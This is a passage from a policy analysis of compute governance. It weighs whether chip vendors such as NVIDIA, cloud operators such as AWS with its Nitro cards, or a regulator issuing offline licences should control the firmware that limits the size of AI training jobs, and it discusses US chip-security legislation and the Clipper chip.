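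Soon afterwards, on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA decided to make the tool compulsory for some customers. According to NVIDIA, these are neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, which will use it for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. NVIDIA said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It did not say in the announcement what will happen to a neocloud that refuses the tool, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, also found no published penalty or enforcement procedure.

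NVIDIA's main leverage is probably its control over future sales. Huang told the Senate committee that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after NVIDIA's inspectors could not complete some of their checks, though it had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Customers seem to understand this leverage. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a computer supplier with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

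Within sixteen months, NVIDIA went from promoting optional tools to requiring a group of customers to use one. The change is consistent with its position on kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence only reads data and cannot disable a chip. But a neocloud that needs NVIDIA's next generation of accelerators now has little choice about monitoring. This suggests that a dominant vendor can impose a governance tool quickly once it decides to. It also suggests that political pressure may determine when it does so, since NVIDIA made the change three days before Huang's Senate testimony.

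Fleet Intelligence also gives NVIDIA nearly every role in the check. The company wrote the program that collects the evidence, certified the chips, chose the reference values and runs the service that determines whether a chip passes. A failed check could expose one of NVIDIA's customers and embarrass the company, so a regulator would want a way to repeat the check without NVIDIA.

### Limiting what a vendor can do with the keys

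Publishing the source code of governance firmware would let operators, rivals and researchers look for hidden conditions like those Dragon Sector reported. They would also need proof that the published code matches the signed file. A reproducible build provides this, because anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one a card reports. NVIDIA has published the source of its Fleet Intelligence program, so customers can see what data it collects, but this does not let them check the decisions of NVIDIA's verification service. On a DPU, the hardware or the unpublished firmware around the governance code could still change the result.

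A separate signing key for the governance code would help keep commercial changes out of it. The card would accept the counting program only if it were signed with the governance key, and would accept nothing else signed with that key. NVIDIA could then release a faster network driver without changing the limit, and an urgent correction to the limit could not also introduce a paid feature. But the main firmware starts the counting program and acts on its output, so whoever signs the main firmware could leave the counting program intact and have the firmware ignore its output. And if NVIDIA held both keys, the separation would depend on its internal procedures.

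Outside auditors could examine both parts of the firmware before release. CNAS recommends that the US government run red-teaming programmes, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and pay rewards for vulnerabilities. These programmes would find ways to evade the limit but could easily miss favouritism. To detect that, auditors could submit identical jobs on NVIDIA's and AMD's accelerators and compare how often and how quickly the cards approved them. Audits would also delay patches, and patching quickly is the vendor's main advantage. A regulator could allow emergency patches to be released immediately and audit them within, say, thirty days, but a harmful change could then run on thousands of cards for a month.

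A legal duty not to discriminate would address market power more directly. NVIDIA would have to certify rivals' accelerators on the same terms and deadlines as its own, publish the technical information they need and provide the governance functions at no extra charge. Enforcement would be difficult because real technical differences can be hard to tell from excuses. If certifying an AMD accelerator took three months longer, NVIDIA might be able to attribute the delay to unfamiliar hardware and extra tests. By the time a court or competition authority had decided whether the delay was fair, the customer might have bought NVIDIA's accelerators instead.

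A vendor that publishes its code, passes its audits and treats rivals fairly can still end support for old cards, so those cards need separate protection. A law could require updates for a fixed number of years. It could also make the vendor deposit its source code and build tools with a third party, which would maintain the cards if the vendor stopped. But the third party could not release a patch unless the cards accepted its signature. On existing BlueField cards, NVIDIA would have to delegate signing authority before it ended support.

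## The case for the cloud operator, and why AWS Nitro does not bind AWS

A cloud operator can apply rules to its tenants today because it runs the servers, knows who rents them and can switch them off. NVIDIA depends on operators to install its firmware, and a regulator has no staff inside the data centre. Under operator custody, the operator would also sign the DPU's firmware and set its policy, and the law would make it responsible for applying the limit.

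Amazon Web Services (AWS) already has all of this control. It designs its own DPUs, the Nitro Cards, signs their firmware and decides which rules they apply. It has also built strong protections into Nitro to stop its own employees from reading a tenant's data. These protections are not enough for compute governance, because they don't bind AWS as a company, as a limit on training runs would have to.

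### What an operator knows about its tenants

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies supplying large amounts of computing power should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Banks already have a similar role under money-laundering law, which requires them to identify customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. A cloud operator would protect developers' models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, check what customers declare and restrict those who break the rules.

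The operator already has much of the necessary data. To send a bill, it has to know how many accelerators a customer rented and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider these records difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. They also give a ceiling on the computation that a customer could have done:

maximum operations = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds of use.

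Multiplying the result by an assumed utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that real jobs reach, gives a more realistic figure. The operator can often check the 1,000-accelerator limit using only the number of accelerators rented. A customer that never rented more than 800 at once cannot have broken the limit on that cloud. If a customer rented 3,000, it might have run three permitted jobs or one illegal one, and the operator would have to look at the traffic between servers to tell which.

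Operators often collect that information too. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that many already measure network traffic and accelerator use to improve their services. Classifying workloads automatically is less developed. In one experiment they cite, software distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

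An operator can also respond in proportion to the problem. It can ask a customer for an explanation, slow a job, reduce the number of accelerators or close the account. The paper rates closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do it. A vendor that sees only attestation reports has much less information and fewer ways to respond.

The operator also pays for most mistakes. If a faulty update blocked every job on the example cluster, 10,000 accelerators would sit idle and tenants would want refunds. This gives the operator a strong reason to test each update on a few servers first and to reverse a bad one quickly. A regulator that made the same mistake might face criticism but would not lose the revenue. The drawback is that the operator also loses revenue when it blocks an illegal job.

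Each operator sees only its own cloud, so a developer could stay below each company's reporting threshold by training part of a model with one company and continuing with another. To catch this, Heim and colleagues suggest standard reporting and privacy-preserving exchanges of information between providers. A regulator would probably have to require these exchanges, since competitors have little reason to share customer records.

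### How Nitro works

According to AWS (2024), Nitro is the platform beneath all modern instances of EC2, AWS's server rental service. An instance can be a virtual machine, which shares a physical server with others, or a whole bare-metal server. The company's white paper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, describes Nitro's three main components.

The Nitro Cards separate AWS's part of the server from the tenant's. The tenant's software runs on the main board, while the cards are self-contained computers with their own processors and firmware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the cards handle networking, storage and the commands that manage the server. Recent networking cards also encrypt traffic between instances, with keys that are unencrypted only in the card's protected memory. A rule enforced by withholding session keys, like the one in the running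 example, would fit this design well.

The Nitro Controller card contains the server's root of trust. If secure boot detects a change to the Controller's own firmware, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server goes out of service. The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked the rest of the server's firmware and signals the chip to let them start.

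The Security Chip keeps working after start-up. It sits between the main processors and the storage that holds the board's firmware, and intercepts attempts to change that firmware. AWS can therefore give a bare-metal tenant full control of the processors without letting the tenant leave modified firmware for the next customer.

The third component is the Nitro Hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. AWS removed almost everything else from it, so it has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell (a command line through which an administrator could log in). Bare-metal servers run without it.

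AWS staff manage servers through a limited set of predefined commands (APIs). AWS says that even its most privileged operators must use these commands, that it authenticates and logs each one, and that none gives access to customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that the Controller never opens an outgoing connection on the management network, but waits for authorised commands from the EC2 control plane, the services AWS uses to run its servers. An outgoing connection from the Controller is therefore a clear sign of a bug or an intrusion. Every legitimate order to a Nitro Card also has to come from AWS.

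New firmware follows a similarly strict route, which AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* sets out:

1. Engineers write and review the design and code. At least one other team member or stakeholder and one engineer with long EC2 experience must approve each change, and significant changes also get a security review.
2. A central build service runs quality and security checks that engineers cannot skip.
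3. An automated pipeline builds and tests the firmware, then signs it. Only the pipeline can use the private signing key, and it logs every signature.
4. A deployment system installs the firmware in waves across different locations and automatically reverses updates that cause unusual behaviour.

This protects the signing key well. A dishonest engineer cannot copy the key to a laptop and sign a private version, and AWS has several chances to catch a mistake before it reaches the whole fleet. AWS can also update the cards while tenants' workloads are running, with almost no noticeable effect. If AWS agreed to add the 1,000-accelerator limit, it could install it everywhere without persuading any other company.

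### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review Nitro's design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced the result in May 2023. The review tested seven claims. Four were that AWS employees have no way to log in to a host, read customers' stored content or read encrypted network traffic, and that no administrative API can access customer content on a host. Two concerned authentication and logging. The seventh was that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can install code directly.

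NCC concluded that the design fully supported all seven security claims. Liguori quotes its finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise [AWS] security claims" in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. According to the Italian edition of the report, *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the reviewers found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. They also found that staff use access tokens that expire quickly, and that quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. The reviewers compared a malicious insider's potential damage to that of a small hardware failure.

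These findings are useful, but they come from a design review. NCC interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents that AWS would not let it copy. It did no practical testing and said it could not confirm that the finished system matched the design. It also gave no assurance about later technical or policy changes.

NCC examined the administrative APIs, the people who use them and the process for developing and deploying software. That scope is reasonable for a tenant worried about curious employees, but it left out the Nitro Cards, the firmware and software on them, the hypervisor and the physical security of the data centres. Of these, a regulator would care most about the firmware that counts accelerators and withholds session keys.

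More importantly, the claims as worded restrict what an employee can do through existing interfaces. On the seventh claim, Redford and Kuan found that even a malicious operator or Nitro developer could not add unauthorised functions, but AWS decides which functions are authorised.

### A tenant exceeds the limit

Suppose AWS owns the example cluster and has added the limit to the firmware of its Nitro Cards. A tenant declares a job on 1,200 accelerators without a permit. The cards withhold their session keys, so the job cannot start communicating.

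The tenant has rented bare-metal servers, so it tries to use the main processors to replace the firmware, but the Security Chip blocks the attempt. The tenant then tries to send the Controller a command to raise the limit, but it has no credentials for AWS's management network. Installing a different operating system doesn't help either, because the traffic still has to go through the cards.

The tenant could declare two jobs of 600 accelerators instead. The cards would allow traffic within each job but block it between the two. If the tenant relayed data between the jobs through an outside server, AWS might notice, because cloud companies meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. If the tenant rented the other 600 through a second company, AWS could investigate who owned both. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the checks that banks use for high-risk customers, which can include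 commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners.

Nitro works well against tenants who try to hide jobs. A determined tenant might still succeed, but it would have to deceive AWS's staff as well as get past the Nitro cards.

### AWS changes the limit

Suppose Amazon wants to train its own model on 5,000 accelerators but has no permit. If AWS has policy authority, its control plane can send the cards a new limit of 5,000. AWS would authenticate, authorise and log the command as usual.

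A regulator could make this harder by requiring firmware that accepts no limit above 1,000 and recognises only the regulator's permits. AWS would then need new firmware, but its engineers could write a version that skips the permit check for jobs from Amazon's own account. Colleagues would review the change, automated tests would confirm it worked as designed, and the pipeline would sign it and record the signature. The deployment system would install it in waves over the following days. AWS could favour an outside customer by adding that customer's account to the exemption.

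All seven claims that NCC reviewed would still be true. Nobody would have logged in to a server, read a tenant's data or installed unsigned code. Other tenants probably wouldn't notice, because AWS designed the updates to be almost imperceptible.

AWS might not need to change the production firmware. Redford and Kuan reported that AWS can return a Nitro component to its initial state and then assign it to a production or non-production environment. AWS also keeps separate Nitro hardware for debugging, because its staff cannot investigate some faults on production servers. The seven claims cover only production hosts, so AWS could perhaps run different firmware on an internal training cluster without violating them. There is no evidence that AWS has used this distinction to avoid a rule.

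Multi-party review does make a secret exemption riskier, because several engineers would have to see the code and any of them could tell a regulator. But all the reviewers work for AWS, and the company could describe the change as a harmless exception for internal workloads. The process therefore offers much less protection against a change AWS itself wants than against an employee acting contrary to the company's wishes.

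NCC counted it in Nitro's favour that AWS and its employees have no business reason to read customers' data, but AWS has a business reason to allow larger jobs, especially if it wants to train large models itself.

This conflict is likely to affect many of the computing jobs that governments care about most. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was done by the largest cloud companies or with them. Google built data centres for its own models, while OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. They warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They recommended extra outside scrutiny and said a company should not be able to avoid the rules by labelling its own training as internal use.

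### When the vendor is also the operator

AWS can change the limit this easily because it is both vendor and operator. Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon acquired in 2015, designs the Nitro hardware, and other AWS teams write the firmware. AWS runs the cards in its own data centres. Any cloud company that designed, signed and ran its own cards could change its limits just as easily.

AWS can change Nitro's firmware on its own. On a BlueField card, NVIDIA signs the lowest layer of firmware and the operator installs it, so each can obstruct the other. They might still cooperate, since both profit from larger jobs, but they would have to agree, and more people would know about the change.

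The merger also gives AWS both the vendor's and the operator's reasons to distort the rule. Annapurna designs Trainium, AWS's own AI accelerator. AWS could make permits work more smoothly for Trainium jobs than for jobs on NVIDIA's accelerators, which would favour both its hardware and its cloud. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because AWS keeps most Nitro Cards in its own buildings, whereas researchers can buy a BlueField card and examine its firmware.

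AWS Outposts is an exception to that arrangement. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, Outposts customers can run AWS software on Nitro hardware in their own facilities. The cards still need firmware signed by AWS. Leaving physical attacks aside, Nitro's design could restrict the company that possesses the hardware if a different organisation controlled signing and deployment, but AWS currently controls both.

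### Which parts of the assurance AWS can change

In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a presentation at a 2026 conference on confidential computing, AWS engineer Matt Wilson divided protection against operator access into hardware, software, contractual and auditable layers. He also said that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". For governance, it helps to group the layers by how AWS could get around them.

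| Kind of assurance | What it does for tenants | How AWS could still change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Gives staff no way to log in to hosts or read customer data | Sign and deploy different firmware |
| Procedural | Requires reviews, logs commands and signatures, and introduces updates gradually | Approve the change through the normal process, or revise the process |
| Contractual | Promises that AWS staff cannot access customers' content | Change a function that the promise does not cover |

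The technical protections are the hardest for an individual employee to defeat, but none of them limits which firmware AWS may approve. Defenders of operator custody could reply that AWS has other ways to earn trust and already uses some of them.

### Audits, proofs and promises

AWS could hire auditors to check the limit as well as data privacy. They would need a much wider scope than NCC had, including the card firmware, the policy commands and any clusters outside the production environment. They would also need to return often, because AWS could deploy an exemption the day after they left. It might be better to give them permanent access to the signing log and advance notice of each release. They could then compare the log with the firmware on randomly chosen cards. But AWS runs the pipeline that writes the log, so the auditors would need independent evidence of what the cards were running.

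Formal verification offers stronger evidence about the code itself because it proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only some inputs. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small part of the Nitro Hypervisor that AWS has verified this way and now uses on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. The engine controls access to each virtual machine's memory and processor state. AWS proved, among other things, that unauthorised software cannot read or alter a virtual machine's private data. Wilson puts the computer-checked proof at 330,000 lines.

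The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware and the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) are correct. So far it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It is about isolation, so it has no bearing on whether a job may use 5,000 accelerators. The engine also runs on the server's main processors, whereas the limit on accelerators would run on the cards.

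AWS could, however, prove a governance rule in the same way. It has already applied formal methods to the Nitro Controller's boot code and to the code that reads incoming commands. The rule in the running example is short, and a proof could show that a particular program never lets an oversized job communicate without a valid permit. An exemption for Amazon's account would make that proof fail. But AWS could sign a different program for the cards to run, and the proof would not cover it. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. For a governance rule, those third parties would also have to confirm that the cards were running the version they had inspected.

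An outsider could make that connection by comparing published firmware hashes with a card's attestation. AWS's current attestation services instead give customers cryptographic proof of what software is running on their own EC2 instances. This proof can show that a tenant's server started with the expected operating system, but a regulator couldn't use it to check whether the Nitro Card beneath that server contained an exemption.

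AWS also vouches for the evidence. A customer checks the attestation from a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment inside an instance, against AWS's root certificate. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide from an independent security company, tells developers to treat AWS as a "centralized point of trust". That may be acceptable for a customer who already trusts AWS with its data. A regulator would want someone else to certify the cards' identity keys and examine the firmware behind each published hash. It might also want a public log to expose secret firmware versions.

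Reputation gives AWS a reason to behave well. Wilson's presentation quotes Corey Quinn, who describes himself as a professional thorn in the company's side but says that Amazon takes security and privacy "deadly seriously". Customers would have good reason to leave if AWS read their data. Some large cloud providers also store classified government information, so losing a government's trust could be expensive.

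But reputation protects privacy better than it would protect a compute limit. AWS would anger customers by reading their data, but a customer allowed to run an illegal job would be pleased, and the people at risk from the resulting model might never learn about the exemption. AWS's good record on privacy is therefore only modest evidence that it would enforce a rule against its own interests.

The contract has a similar gap. AWS promises in the Nitro passage of its service terms, reproduced in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, that its personnel cannot access customers' content. The passage doesn't restrict what firmware AWS may install. The customer agreement is between AWS and the customer, so a regulator would not normally be a party to it, and a customer that benefited from an exemption would have no reason to sue.

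A government could place a separate obligation on AWS. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing large compute providers, much as governments license operators of other critical infrastructure, and making their access to advanced chips depend on compliance. They also propose spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of the AI developers they supply. Under such a licence, AWS could lose far more by granting a secret exemption than it gained from one training run. The penalty would deter AWS only if the regulator had a realistic chance of discovering the exemption.

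## The case for giving a regulator the keys

A fine deters AWS from signing a secret exemption only if someone is likely to discover the exemption. A regulator with its own key could refuse the exemption in advance. The DPUs would carry traffic for AWS's 5,000-accelerator job only with a permit that AWS could not sign itself, so AWS would have to apply for one like any other operator.

### Why a public authority

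The limit of 1,000 accelerators is a political choice because it requires weighing the danger of large training runs against the research and business they make possible. People who dislike the result need a way to change it. A legislature can give a regulator the power to make that choice and can later take it away. An operator that is refused by the regulator can usually challenge the decision in court. The public has no comparable way to challenge how NVIDIA uses its signing key.

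A regulator also has no product to favour, whereas NVIDIA and AWS both lose revenue when they enforce the limit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence to use a chip, because they might, for example, want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. A regulator can also impose the limit on an operator that would not adopt it voluntarily.

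Regulated companies can still influence an agency that sells nothing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report about the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The department's agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, the NVIDIA customer suspected of smuggling, when NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

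The same episode shows how a public agency can be held to account. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. House Democrats opened their own inquiry into whether NVIDIA holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family had affected his decisions. A vendor's records of what it signed, and for whom, would be much less likely to become public.

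### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing makes a chip stop working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. CNAS and RAND described the idea in January 2024, and Petrie then designed a minimal version that could reach existing chips as a firmware update. The chip never needs a connection to the regulator, because its owner can deliver the licence as a small file. The process has five steps:

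1. The owner reads the ID of each chip and sends the list to the regulator, along with any details the regulator requires about location and purpose. Email would be enough.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip. The licence contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor.
3. The chip checks that the ID is its own, that the number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
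4. If every check passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter. Otherwise it requests another licence and refuses to compute.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last just under seven days:

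10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds.

The design needs three hardware features. Firmware verification (the signature check in secure boot) and rollback protection together keep the owner from running firmware without the licence check. The third feature is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. The chip stores the last licence number there. If the owner could restore an old copy of that memory, they could reuse one licence for ever. Petrie concluded from public documentation that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator probably has all three features.

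The amount of protected memory could limit how often the regulator issues licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these. If a chip had 100 and blew one for each licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years and monthly licences in about eight. A chip without suitable memory could instead create a request containing random data each time it started. The regulator would sign that exact request, so an old response could not be reused.

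Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. These figures are rough because they depend on chip details that manufacturers don't publish. The design also has a more lasting dependence on the manufacturer, which signs the firmware containing the regulator's public key. Whoever signs that firmware can replace the key or remove the licence check.

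### What changes on a DPU

On an accelerator, the chip that checks the licence also does the valuable computation. A DPU only connects the accelerators to the network, so its clock cycles are a poor measure of how hard they are running. Hours of operation would be a more sensible unit for metering. The DPU could also count the data it carries, but that would penalise harmless jobs that use the network heavily.

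When the licence expires, the DPU can close the network but cannot switch off the accelerators. A training job spread over many racks would stop almost at once, but a job inside a single NVL72 rack could continue over NVLink until it needed data from outside the rack. This is probably acceptable for a limit aimed at very large jobs.

A harder problem is that an operator could remove the DPU and install an ordinary network card with no licence check. Swapping the card would not help if the accelerator itself required a licence to run. Petrie and Aarne consider a replacement network card one promising place to enforce rules, but warn that added hardware may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator. They propose a secure enclosure around both that either shows evidence of tampering or permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. Without an enclosure, the accelerator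 would need firmware that rejects unknown cards, and the regulator would then depend on a second set of signing keys.

On a BlueField card, the licence check would have to be in the firmware that NVIDIA signs. A regulator would also need NVIDIA to confirm that the card has reliable rollback protection and enough spare protected memory.

Licensing DPUs instead of accelerators would at least reduce the administrative work. If each DPU serves four accelerators, as in the NVL72, the example cluster has 2,500 DPUs. Weekly licensing would then require about 130,000 renewals a year, compared with 520,000 for the accelerators.

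### Licences that force an update

Petrie and Aarne's design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), lets a group of named key holders update the rules on a device. But the operator can veto an update by not installing it. A licence can remove this veto by requiring a minimum firmware version.

Suppose version 8 corrects a flaw that lets one accelerator join two jobs. The regulator writes "minimum version 8" into the next set of licences. A card running version 7 rejects the new licence, and when its current one runs out, it stops carrying traffic. The operator has to install version 8 or let the cluster sit idle. But version 7 must already contain the code that reads the minimum, so the operator still has to agree to install the first version that includes it. The regulator also cannot demand a version that NVIDIA has not signed.

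Short licences bring new rules into force sooner but leave less time to recover if something goes wrong at the regulator. The figures below are for the example cluster and assume that cards run continuously, the operator renews each licence halfway through, and the new licence replaces what remains of the old one.

| Licence length, and longest wait for a new rule | Renewals a year for 2,500 DPUs | Longest regulator outage the cluster could survive |
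|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1.8 million | 12 hours |
| 7 days | about 260,000 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | about 61,000 | 15 days |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 6 months |

Petrie expects software to handle most of the reporting and renewal, so even 260,000 renewals might not trouble a large operator. An outage is the greater worry, because with daily licences a cyberattack on the regulator could stop every licensed cluster in the country by the next morning. Thirty-day licences seem a more reasonable starting point for routine rules, though they would leave a dangerous flaw open for up to a month.

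An operator could keep running the old firmware for longer by saving licences. Two unused 30-day licences would give it 60 more days. Petrie proposes making the operator prove, through attestation, that its chips have used their earlier licences before the regulator issues more.

### Signing, licensing and giving orders

A regulator that signs firmware has the most power. If the cards accept only its signature, even AWS could no longer approve an exemption in its own pipeline. But the regulator would need engineers who can read the code and find hidden exceptions, and a slow review could leave thousands of cards open to attack. The regulator could also add surveillance or a remote off switch. The cards could instead require signatures from both the regulator and the vendor, so that neither could release firmware alone, though either could still delay an urgent patch.

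A regulator that signs only licences or policy files can change the limit within the range the firmware allows, or stop cards by withholding licences, but it cannot add new functions to the card. This arrangement could work well on BlueField if NVIDIA signed the firmware that contains the check. On Nitro, however, AWS could sign firmware that ignores the regulator's files. A regulator therefore needs more say in signing firmware when the operator has more control over it.

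A regulator that holds no key can also order a company to act. It might require NVIDIA to include the limit in every new card, or AWS to open its signing log to inspectors. Orders can apply to old hardware as well as new, and they leave technical decisions with the companies that understand the product. However, the card does not stop a company that disobeys, so the regulator has to detect the violation and punish it afterwards.

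### US law in December 2026

American lawmakers have so far chosen to give orders. The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for security mechanisms on AI chips, was still a bill in early December 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March. Supporters then tried to add its provisions to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions.

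In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the director of one advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain because Congress had little time left and disagreed about spending and Iran.

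The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help establish whether someone has diverted a chip illegally, but it need not be electronic. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, which is much weaker evidence than a signed report from a device. Under the strictest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the chip would send signals that reveal its location.

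The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to impose the basic requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for an assessment and up to two more for Commerce to require them, if it chose to. Exporters would also have to report evidence of tampering. A later version of the bill, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, makes the basic requirement depend on how far it fits official recommendations.

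Before the bill was introduced in 2025, Representative Bill Foster described an idea closer to offline licensing. He told Reuters he wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The main requirement in the committee's version covers only tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the draft bill as avoiding mandatory kill switches and prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. It adds that the draft postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

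The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the government a different power. Lau and colleagues say its updated version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Commerce already requires export licences for advanced chips, but a licence only permits a company to ship a product. The chip never checks the licence, and it keeps working if Commerce later revokes it.

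Commerce also issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 about renting chips remotely, which addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips in overseas data centres. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the rule concerns who may use the chips, so it too relies on legal duties rather than a key.

None of these measures would let a regulator sign firmware, set a limit on the size of a job or withhold an operating licence. They cover AI chips and access to them, so a separate network card might well fall outside their scope. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. An agency that signed firmware for every governed card would need a much larger technical team and probably a new law.

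### How a government could misuse the keys

Each of Petrie's licences names one device, so that an operator can't use the same licence on thousands of chips. This also lets a government choose whom to shut down. It could renew a favoured company's licences and delay those of a rival, or of an AI developer that had criticised the government, without issuing an order that a judge or journalist could examine.

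A licence that cannot single out a device would remove much of this power. Each month, the regulator could publish one signed file that works on every card of a given model. It could then refuse one operator only by refusing them all. But stolen and smuggled cards would also keep working, and stopping those was one of Petrie's main aims. The regulator could instead combine a general licence with a public list of excluded cards, with a reason for each exclusion, so that it could still refuse particular cards but not in secret.

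Judicial review helps only if the cluster keeps running while the court considers the case. A seven-day licence would expire long before most hearings. The law could require the regulator to renew licences during an appeal unless a judge agreed there was an emergency. US export law is a poor model because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A regulator with the same exemption would lose one of its main advantages over a vendor.

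The temptation to withhold licences would be greater with clusters abroad. During a trade dispute, Washington could stop a foreign operator's DPUs by letting their licences lapse. Politics already affects who may buy American chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers. A licence decision could go further than an export decision, which affects future sales, by stopping a data centre that already depends on the hardware.

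A law could let the regulator refuse a licence only for specific reasons, such as tampering or a job without a permit, and not over trade disputes. The firmware could add a stronger safeguard by always allowing jobs of up to 1,000 accelerators without a licence. A hostile regulator could then stop the largest training runs but not a hospital's servers. However, an operator running only small jobs could ignore minimum firmware versions, since it would never need a licence.

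Regular renewals could also become a form of surveillance. The regulator would learn which company has which cards and how much it uses them, and Petrie's application form could include fields for location and purpose. Some supporters want these records. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep a register of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, because it could help verify a future treaty. A company might reasonably fear that a foreign government would use the register to choose targets for spying.

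To renew a licence, the regulator needs a device ID and proof that the card ran approved firmware, so it does not have to collect the contents of a model or its training data. flexHEG would check compliance on the device itself, so the developer could prove it without revealing those details. Its open-source design would let outsiders look for back doors. A law could limit how long the regulator keeps its records and prohibit other agencies from using them.

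### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, the 1993 design that NVIDIA cited in its case against kill switches, encrypted phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen. Each chip had a secret unit key, which the US government split into two parts to reassure the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, held one part, and a division of the Treasury Department held the other. Neither part was useful alone, so investigators needed both agencies to cooperate.

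The split offered some protection against a dishonest employee or a theft at one agency, but much less against the government itself, because both agencies answered to the same president. A foreign buyer had no reason to regard them as independent of each other. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not freely check it for weaknesses.

For each conversation, a chip sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the conversation's session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key so that the two agencies could help recover it. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the conversation unless the block passed a check. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described a flaw in this check. The checksum was 16 bits long and had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks and test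 them until one passed. The other chip would accept the false block, but investigators could not recover the session key from it.

Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average with the device he tested. That was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for email or stored files. The attack would not carry over directly to an operating licence, because guessing a modern digital signature is not feasible. It still shows the risk of putting a control in a device when the person who physically holds the device has a reason to defeat the control and can keep trying in private.

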